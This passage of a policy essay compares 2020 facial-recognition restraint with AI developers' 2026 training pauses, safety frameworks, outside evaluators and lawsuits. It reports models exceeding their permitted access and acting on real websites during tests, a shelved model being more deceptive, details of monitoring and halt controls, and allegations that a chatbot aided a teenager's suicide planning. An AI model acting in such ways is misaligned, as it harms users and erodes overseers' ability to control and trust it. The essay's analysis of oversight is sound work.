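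Counting model releases is a poor way to measure danger, since many new versions are only slightly better than the last. Facial recognition was also changing while people argued about it. Rob Jenkins, a professor who studies face recognition, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he used to warn people the systems didn't work and now warned them that they did. He said in testimony published by openparliament.ca that the technology would keep changing during any moratorium. The AI researcher Andrew Ng used the same fact to oppose a European plan to suspend face recognition in public places for three to five years, writing in *The Problem With the EU’s Moratorium on Face Recognition* that "five years is an eternity in AI."

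BIPA is good evidence that a rule can still apply as technology changes. Eighteen years after it passed, people were using it to sue over iPhones and smart glasses. A rule about consent doesn't need rewriting each time the software improves. A rule about testing AI models before release might also last, provided it didn't depend on a fixed threshold such as an amount of computing used in training.

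The more serious difficulty is that some steps in AI may be irreversible. Facebook acted late, but it could still delete its templates, and doing so benefited its users. Barnett argues that deleting a dangerous model would not be enough, because nobody has found a way to prove that every copy is gone. He also thinks there may be no clear warning before a model becomes that dangerous, so he recommends acting early.

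His argument applies only to models that could cause or lead to a catastrophe, and people disagree about when, if ever, developers will train one. If a chatbot libels someone, a remedy six years later is still worth having. Buolamwini's example of the billion deleted templates is encouraging about harms of that sort, but much less so about a harm that has to be prevented the first time.

### Governments and restraint

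Governments never agreed with each other about facial recognition, and Virginia and New Orleans reversed their bans. But a city that gave up face searches risked leaving a few cases unsolved, and it was no worse off if a neighboring police force kept using the technology.

A national government that holds back its AI developers may fear that a rival will overtake them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026) asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it couldn't confirm that Beijing was honoring it, and whether Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead. Companies have used this fear to argue against regulation. According to Tech Policy Press, the heads of Google, OpenAI and Meta talked of welcoming regulation in 2023 but later cited competition with China when they urged Congress not to regulate in any meaningful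 way.

The US government has also penalized a developer for setting limits. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The department then designated the company a supply chain risk. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, Fortune (2026) reported. A second designation, under a different statute, remained in force because a federal appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend it while the case went on.

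The first ruling did not oblige the department to remain a customer. Its chief technology officer had said in June that it was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk. Police who lost Rekognition could also go to another vendor, but they had no comparable way of punishing Amazon. Other AI developers have presumably noticed the difference. A developer that pauses voluntarily may lose a large customer and make an enemy of the government, a much greater sacrifice than Microsoft made in 2020. A federal government that wants faster development can also try to override state and local rules.

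The first of two good replies is that governments don't always want speed. Bochinski complains that the US administration held back Claude Fable and put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 through a similar process, while Americans could freely download a comparable Chinese model. If he is right, the administration was willing to slow American companies even when a rival gained from it, though his complaint also shows how unpopular that can be with the companies' customers.

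The other reply comes from history. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected cases of abandoned technology in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). By his count, states have pursued or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and given up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological weapons. He thinks people underestimate how often this happens because weapons nobody built are easy to forget. Barnett adds that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

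Maas does not promise the same for AI. He thinks restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing during development. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. These conditions are missing or weaker in AI, where each new model can go on sale within months and help pay for the next one.

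## Voluntary pauses by frontier AI developers

The voluntary pause is the easiest of the three mechanisms to apply to frontier AI because a company needs nobody's permission to stop. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, then dropped the promise in February 2026. OpenAI stopped some of its work several times between July and October 2026. As with the vendors' pauses of 2020, it matters what the company stops, for how long, what lets it start again, and who can check.

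### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organization. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists conditions for halting development among the features these frameworks share.

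Anthropic built its policy from if-then rules. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to have stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model. If those protections weren't ready before its models reached the next level of capability, it would pause development and deployment. This scope was very broad because it covered training as well as sales. The pause also had an exit condition, since it would last until the safeguards were ready. But Anthropic left the safeguards for the highest levels largely undefined, and it would decide for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold.

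The policy also had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing toward a global catastrophe. Under the much more permissive second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund point out that this made every commitment conditional in principle, although many people had read the promise to pause as binding.

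The policy still changed what the company did. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons for the relevant models. The company says it has also applied the safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. A promise to pause can thus be useful even if the company never pauses, because it gives the company a reason to build the safeguards, which is usually cheaper than stopping.

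### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, released on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had been hard to tell whether models had crossed its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

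Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. It wrote that policy had instead shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth. It also doubted that one company could ever meet the highest requirements alone. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others carried on, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Of its arguments, this one matters most for pauses in general. Microsoft's Brad Smith made a similar argument in 2020 about leaving the police market to less scrupulous vendors, and both deserve caution. The argument is somewhat stronger for frontier AI, because a catastrophe caused by any developer's model could reach everyone, so one company's pause adds little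 safety if its competitors continue. By contrast, when a vendor stops selling face searches to a police force that has no other supplier, the people in that city are better off whatever happens elsewhere. But every developer can make the argument about rivals, including the ones Anthropic is worried about.

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also acknowledged a flaw in the old design. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it.

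### What replaced the promise

Under version 3.0, Anthropic will keep some of its old commitments, mainly the protections it already had in place, whatever its rivals do. The others, including security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report, which describes what its models can do, how they might cause harm and why the company decided to proceed. An independent reviewer has to examine the report only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version.

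Anthropic has also newly committed to making a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective, provided the cost is comparable. It used to start with strict future safeguards, which it might relax if rivals did not adopt them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The new rule more accurately reflects what Anthropic is likely to do, but if every developer adopted it, each could wait for another to go first.

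Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, at first viewed the change rather negatively but came to view it more favorably. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. However, they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They valued the new reports, though they noted that Anthropic would still largely be assessing itself. They added that if no company can realistically stop alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

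Their point about honesty is fair, but it overlooks some of the value of a promise that is awkward to keep. Under the old policy, critics could have held Anthropic to a pause whenever its safeguards fell short. Now they have to dispute the reasoning in a long report. In August 2026, after several developers disclosed that models had exceeded their permitted access during tests, Anthropic published 186 pages on its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed these safeguards.

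### How well developers have kept other promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on these commitments, using what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

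The worst results were for protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about

16 × 17% ÷ 5 ≈ 54%

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guards its models carefully but publishes nothing about it would score zero, and OpenAI scored high partly because it published more. None of the eight commitments was a promise to pause, so the study can't show whether a company would keep one. It does show that outsiders can confirm little about security, which was one of the safeguards Anthropic's pause was supposed to last until the company had in place.

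Companies' own accounts are less useful. OpenAI (2025) published an update describing its progress on the promises it had made at international AI summits and saying it "remains committed" to fulfilling them. The update included no outside scoring.

### What OpenAI stopped in the summer of 2026

News reports disagree about when OpenAI first paused. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dated the first halt to July. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company "would pause" some training. The confusion is understandable, because OpenAI stopped different kinds of work at different times:

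| When | What stopped | What OpenAI required before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| July | Running frontier models on research computers with code or internet tools | Approval of each job under tighter controls |
| Two weeks, apparently over by August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stronger, tested research systems and wider monitoring |
| Still on hold on August 18 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence of good behavior from smaller runs |
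| Late September to October 1 | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | A confirmed fix and further testing |

OpenAI had disclosed a smaller pause on July 20. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing it fail in ways the company's tests had missed.

OpenAI's July halt, listed in the table, followed an incident involving another AI company, Hugging Face, in which models under test exceeded their permitted access. OpenAI restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what else could resume. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

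OpenAI announced the two-week pause on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the software rewards successful attempts. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense, and Fortune (2026) also reported it as finished. If it had ended by August 18, it began no later than August 4. OpenAI did not give a starting date, though Altman may have been referring to the same pause in July.

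One reason for the slowdown was an upcoming model called Astra. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, not only before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had slowed Astra's release. On August 18, many jobs involving Astra were still paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

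This is the clearest case of a safety framework helping to stop a developer's work. OpenAI acted when it suspected the model had crossed the threshold, without waiting for proof, which avoids some of the difficulty Anthropic had with ambiguous tests. But the delay was short, and by September 11 GPT-6 Astra was on sale and popular enough to strain OpenAI's computers, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The company was also rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023.

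OpenAI's own staff judged whether each condition had been satisfied. Under the framework, an internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Under new monitoring rules, if the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert about a training run is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run.

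### The September pause and the shelved model

On September 20 a model in training again went beyond its permitted access, and OpenAI stopped that run. It then extended the pause to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any work in which those models used tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. The wider pause may have been shorter, because Condon reported that the company decided on it hours after disclosing other incidents on September 25. In that case, the affected run would have stopped for about eleven days and the other work for about six.

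OpenAI's conditions for resuming were fairly specific. It would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap in its controls and after further attempts to find weaknesses in the system, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It told the press, more loosely, that it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which was also for OpenAI to judge.

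Frontier training resumed without live internet access. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test the systems that contain them, and a central control can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During the pause, OpenAI had also proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted that making these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power was still an aspiration. Publishing the arguments would at least let outsiders check them before a company resumed training.

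On September 28 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

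Shelving a model is more like withdrawing a product than pausing training. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI could keep working on the successor. The decision probably protected users from a worse model and must have lost OpenAI some sales, but it did not require the company to stop making its models more capable.

### What a training pause costs

A vendor that refuses a class of customers gives up their revenue but can keep improving its product and selling it to everyone else, as Amazon, IBM and Microsoft could in 2020. A developer that stops training may lose no customers right away, but it delays its next model while its rivals keep working.

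OpenAI's two pauses with known lengths lasted two weeks and at most eleven days. Suppose a developer had the 93-day lead that Raschka measured between the best closed and open-weight models. If it had stopped everything for both periods, it would have used up

(14 + 11) ÷ 93 ≈ 27%

of the lead. The true cost to OpenAI was probably smaller, since it never stopped everything during the first pause. A year's pause, which is what Amazon first promised, would have used up such a lead almost four times over.

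The new safeguards may cost more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. If the company has a fixed number of chips, work that used to take 100 units now takes 120, so it can do only

100 ÷ 120 ≈ 83%

as much of that work. This amounts to losing about two months in every year. The figure varies a good deal between tasks, and OpenAI can buy more chips, but it suggests that counting days of pause is a poor way to measure how much a developer has given up for safety.

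OpenAI also had commercial reasons to keep going. Its revenue had grown 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. These pressures make the pauses more credible as a sacrifice than Microsoft's in 2020.

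The pause also had benefits for OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left without it. Several senior safety staff had already left. Altman said new models would still come out soon and the delay would affect later releases, so customers had little reason to notice the pause at the time.

### Whether rivals paused too

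Anthropic did not join OpenAI's August pause. Both companies were giving selected partners early access to models and slowing some releases, but Axios noted that neither was stopping. In October 2026, Anthropic took a narrower step that still allowed it to continue training. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. No other large developer seems to have announced a training halt like OpenAI's.

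In June 2026, Anthropic published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors, which ended with a call for a joint slowdown in development. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

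Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each leading developer could keep its place if all of them slowed down but would fall behind if it slowed down alone, so each has a reason to continue even if it would prefer that everyone stopped. OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can still stop alone for a couple of weeks, but the dilemma is a much bigger obstacle to a pause of several months.

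According to Siddiqui, Altman raised the idea of a coordinated pause at a staff meeting in September and warned that competitors might refuse. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. That day, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed.

### Competition law and the White House

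Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer. The plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down on its own, and their lead lawyer argued that leaving safety to private agreements between powerful companies was itself dangerous.

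The claim may be hard to prove. Executives who publicly agree with an essay have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and the main halts that followed were OpenAI's, each after an incident in its own systems. But even an unsuccessful lawsuit can discourage cooperation. According to Just Security, company lawyers are unwilling to let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere, even about security, because the law is unclear. Felstead (2026) had warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent the kind of verified joint pause Anthropic wanted.

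Amazon, IBM and Microsoft avoided this antitrust problem in 2020 by each announcing separate terms. They did not need an agreement because none of them risked losing a technological race by refusing to serve the police. A long training pause is harder to sustain without assurances from rivals, and those assurances would worry an antitrust lawyer.

Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and suggested that the government mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. In the last full week of September, President Donald Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But he later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot. Trump did not specifically refuse to protect companies from antitrust claims, so the government could still permit a joint pause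 without ordering one, though his remarks make even that look unlikely for now.

By early December the companies had not announced a coordinated pause. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed. The article cast doubt on whether all the developers would agree on one. On November 30 OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It called for limits, which would change over time, on how far AI can exceed human abilities. It also called for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each threshold.

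The proposal would turn Anthropic's old promise into a rule for all developers, which answers the objection about rivals. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that it does not yet set the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh for an opening proposal, but until someone sets the threshold, a developer could accept it without changing anything. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman supports independent auditors and shared standards but does not think pacing means stopping.

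### Who can see a pause

Reporters could check whether vendors kept their 2020 promises because the customers were public bodies that left records. A training run has no customer and happens on computers that the developer owns or rents. If no new model appears for three months, a rival or a journalist can't tell whether the company paused or had nothing ready.

Liu relayed online commenters' suspicion that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for training that had gone badly. They also asked what evidence users would see that OpenAI had finished securing its systems. There is no sign that OpenAI faked its pauses, and it disclosed embarrassing incidents along with them. But it chose what to disclose, and it apparently described the two-week pause in detail only after the pause had ended.

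Both companies have since brought in outside evaluators. On October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

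| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| What the company may remove | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Power over publication | No veto | May request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has admitted more organizations, but an assessor whose agreed scope is one model's behavior may never see whether the company has stopped training another. The power to request a delay could also be important during a pause, because a finding that a developer restarted too early is much less useful if it appears after the next model is on sale.

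The comparison with bank examiners makes these arrangements look stronger than they are. An examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only report what it finds. The developers still decide when to pause and when to resume. OpenAI's assessors also arrived about six weeks after the September pause ended, too late to observe it from the inside.

Outsiders with access can still learn things the public can't. On October 20, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that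 Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

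## Lawsuits against AI developers

A lawsuit, unlike a voluntary pause, does not depend on the developer's willingness. It does need a law that the developer has broken and somebody with the right to sue over it. Copyright law comes closest to working on AI developers as BIPA worked on Facebook, because copyright owners can also claim fixed damages. Families have used much older law to sue over deaths they blame on chatbots. These rights differ mainly in what a person has to prove:

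| Right to sue | Who can use it | Proof of loss | Fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPA | Someone whose face, voice or fingerprint a company scanned | Not needed | $1,000 or $5,000 |
| Federal copyright law | The owner of a registered work | Not needed | Usually $750 to $150,000 per work |
| Product liability and wrongful death | An injured person or a dead person's family | Needed | None |
| California's companion chatbot law | Someone injured by a violation | Needed | At least $1,000 per violation |

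### How pirated books cost Anthropic $1.5 billion

Between early 2021 and July 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from three pirate collections, Books3, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying them. In February 2024 the company hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. It then spent many millions of dollars on print books, which contractors cut up and scanned. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024.

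Anthropic's defense was fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that some of Anthropic's copying was fair use and some was not.

Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative" and stressed that the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work. The authors had argued that AI models would produce a flood of competing books, but he compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced the paper copies, which it destroyed, with digital ones.

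Judge Alsup ruled that keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic had kept the books even after deciding never to train on some of them again, and all four fair use factors counted against the company. Alsup ordered a trial on that part of the case.

The three authors also wanted to sue on behalf of other copyright owners. Anthropic objected that working out which books it had taken and who owned them would be a nightmare. Alsup's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) answered this objection with the company's own records. Anthropic had downloaded catalogs that listed the books' titles and standard numbers, and it had used such data to find duplicates. On July 17 Alsup certified a class for books from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror, but not for those from Books3, for which Anthropic had less information. Owners qualified only if the book had a standard number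 and they had registered the copyright in time.

Class certification greatly increased Anthropic's potential liability in a lawsuit brought by three authors. Anthropic asked an appeals court to step in, warning in its brief of "hundreds of billions of dollars in statutory damages", Law360 reported. In August 2025, before the appeals court acted, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

### About $3,000 a book

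A copyright owner can choose a fixed sum instead of proving a loss. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 per work, rising to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The settlement covers 482,460 works:

482,460 × $750 ≈ $362 million at the usual minimum

$1.5 billion ÷ 482,460 ≈ $3,100 per work in the settlement

482,460 × $150,000 ≈ $72.4 billion at the maximum

The authors and publishers therefore got about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum, before legal costs. The limits on who could join also saved Anthropic a great deal. In court papers, Anthropic had estimated damages based on five million different works, which would come to $750 billion at $150,000 each. Fewer than 500,000 works made the final list. Owners of the other books keep their claims, but without a timely registration they generally can't get fixed damages, so few will find it worthwhile to sue.

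Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Many objectors thought the sum was too low. She answered them partly by citing the decision that approved Facebook's $650 million biometric settlement. The judge in that case had warned that multiplying fixed damages across a huge class might violate the defendant's constitutional rights, so a court might have reduced a larger verdict.

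By April 2026, owners had claimed 91% of the listed works, a very high rate for a class action. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed the approval, but the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website still listed the first payments, about 70% of each award, as expected in the week of November 23.

### What Anthropic changed

The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated copies. Some objectors wanted it to delete its models, credit authors in Claude's answers or stop training on scanned books, but Martínez-Olguín ruled that these demands went beyond the settlement. Anthropic stated that no books from the two collections were in the training data of its commercially released models. Owners gave up claims about past copying for training, but they can still sue over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic did on or after August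 25, 2025.

The biggest change began before the lawsuit. In February 2024, Anthropic hired a man to find a new way to get books. That spring he asked major publishers about licenses but let the talks lapse, and the company began buying print copies in bulk. Alsup found that it had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". After it stopped using them, its models suffered a "performance hit", and it looked for purchased books good enough to make up the difference.

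This is better evidence of deterrence than anything in the facial recognition cases, where it was hard to show that companies obeyed BIPA before anyone sued them. Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, changed how it trained its models because of a legal risk, and its models were worse for a while as a result. But it gave up only the use that seemed legally riskiest. It kept the pirated library, which is what it ended up paying for, and the legal route it found let it train on as many books as it liked.

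### The copyright cases still to come

Alsup's ruling left the question open for other developers. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled that training on authors' books was fair use, in a case against Meta. But he thought that competition from a flood of AI-written books, which lawyers call "market dilution", could defeat the defense in a case with better evidence. Thirteen authors have asked to appeal his decision, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

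Another federal appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research start-up that had used content from the database Westlaw. The court noted that the case did not involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect to argue over its reasoning in generative AI cases anyway. US courts had not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work as of November 5, 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

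The largest pending dispute is a group of about a dozen cases against OpenAI, including those of the Authors Guild and The New York Times. Judge Sidney Stein has to decide whether OpenAI's training was fair use, and he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups in November, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. If every one of them qualified for fixed damages, the range would be

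10,800,000 × $750 = $8.1 billion

10,800,000 × $150,000 = $1.62 trillion

OpenAI could probably survive the first figure but not the second. Rijo's title indicates that OpenAI quotes briefs from the US government and others in its defense. Writers and publishers continue to sue without waiting for Stein. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright suits that month.

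If OpenAI lost, training data would become much more expensive, which might slow some developers, especially the poorer ones. A company that can afford licenses for millions of books could carry on, with fewer competitors.

### Deaths blamed on chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders. She argued that the app was a defective product whose makers had been negligent and had failed to warn families of its dangers.

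The defendants replied that a chatbot's words are speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, saying she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. She also ruled that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

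Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from talking to his family and helped him plan his suicide. They say OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but did not end the conversations. They claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It says that ChatGPT urged him more than a hundred times to seek help, and that he broke the company's terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards.

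More cases followed in 2026:

- CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.
- A disabled man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his mania before he attempted suicide, according to Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*.
- Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more negligence suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.
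- The parents of a woman with epilepsy blame her death on a schedule ChatGPT drew up for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They argue that it was practicing medicine without a license.

These are all allegations, and causation will be the hardest part to prove. Someone who kills himself after talking to a chatbot may already have been in danger, so a jury has to decide whether he would have lived if the software had behaved differently. Plaintiffs suing under BIPA don't have this problem, because they only have to show that the company failed to get consent.

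The products have changed since the families sued. OpenAI admitted on the day of the Raines' lawsuit that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls about a month later. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, the app's main feature.

Other pressures besides the lawsuits may also have contributed to both changes. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and bereaved parents testified in the Senate the same month. The day before Character.AI's announcement, two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators but, like Facebook in 2021, did not mention being sued. Still, much of what reporters and senators knew came from the families' complaints, which quoted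 long passages of the conversations. The lawsuits probably mattered at least as much for the evidence they provided as for the financial threat they posed to the companies.

These cases show that ordinary injury law can apply to a frontier AI developer. But they concern how a chatbot treats vulnerable people, which OpenAI can improve without slowing its work on more capable models.

### BIPA and AI products

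BIPA suits now reach beyond fingerprint clocks. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *From Timeclocks To AI Notetakers* (2026), an overview by a law firm that advises companies, lists new targets, including meeting software, call centers, drive-throughs and automated job interviews. Plaintiffs typically allege that software made a biometric template by analyzing an ordinary recording, without anybody being told.

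One example is AI meeting assistants, which join video calls, transcribe them and label who said what. In December 2025 an Illinois woman, Katelin Cruz, sued one provider, Fireflies.AI, over a meeting she had attended. She had no account with Fireflies and says she never agreed to anything. She alleges that its software made a voiceprint of her to tell the speakers apart.

A recording of a voice is not a voiceprint under BIPA, so much depends on what the software does with it. Defendants argue that they keep nothing, or that they separate voices without identifying anyone. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner warns that judges have sometimes considered this a question of fact, which makes a case expensive to defend even if the company would eventually win. If 100,000 people in Illinois had spoken in such meetings, the minimum damages would be

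100,000 × $1,000 = $100 million

That could close a small software company. A likelier result is a geographic carve-out, with speaker labels switched off in Illinois.

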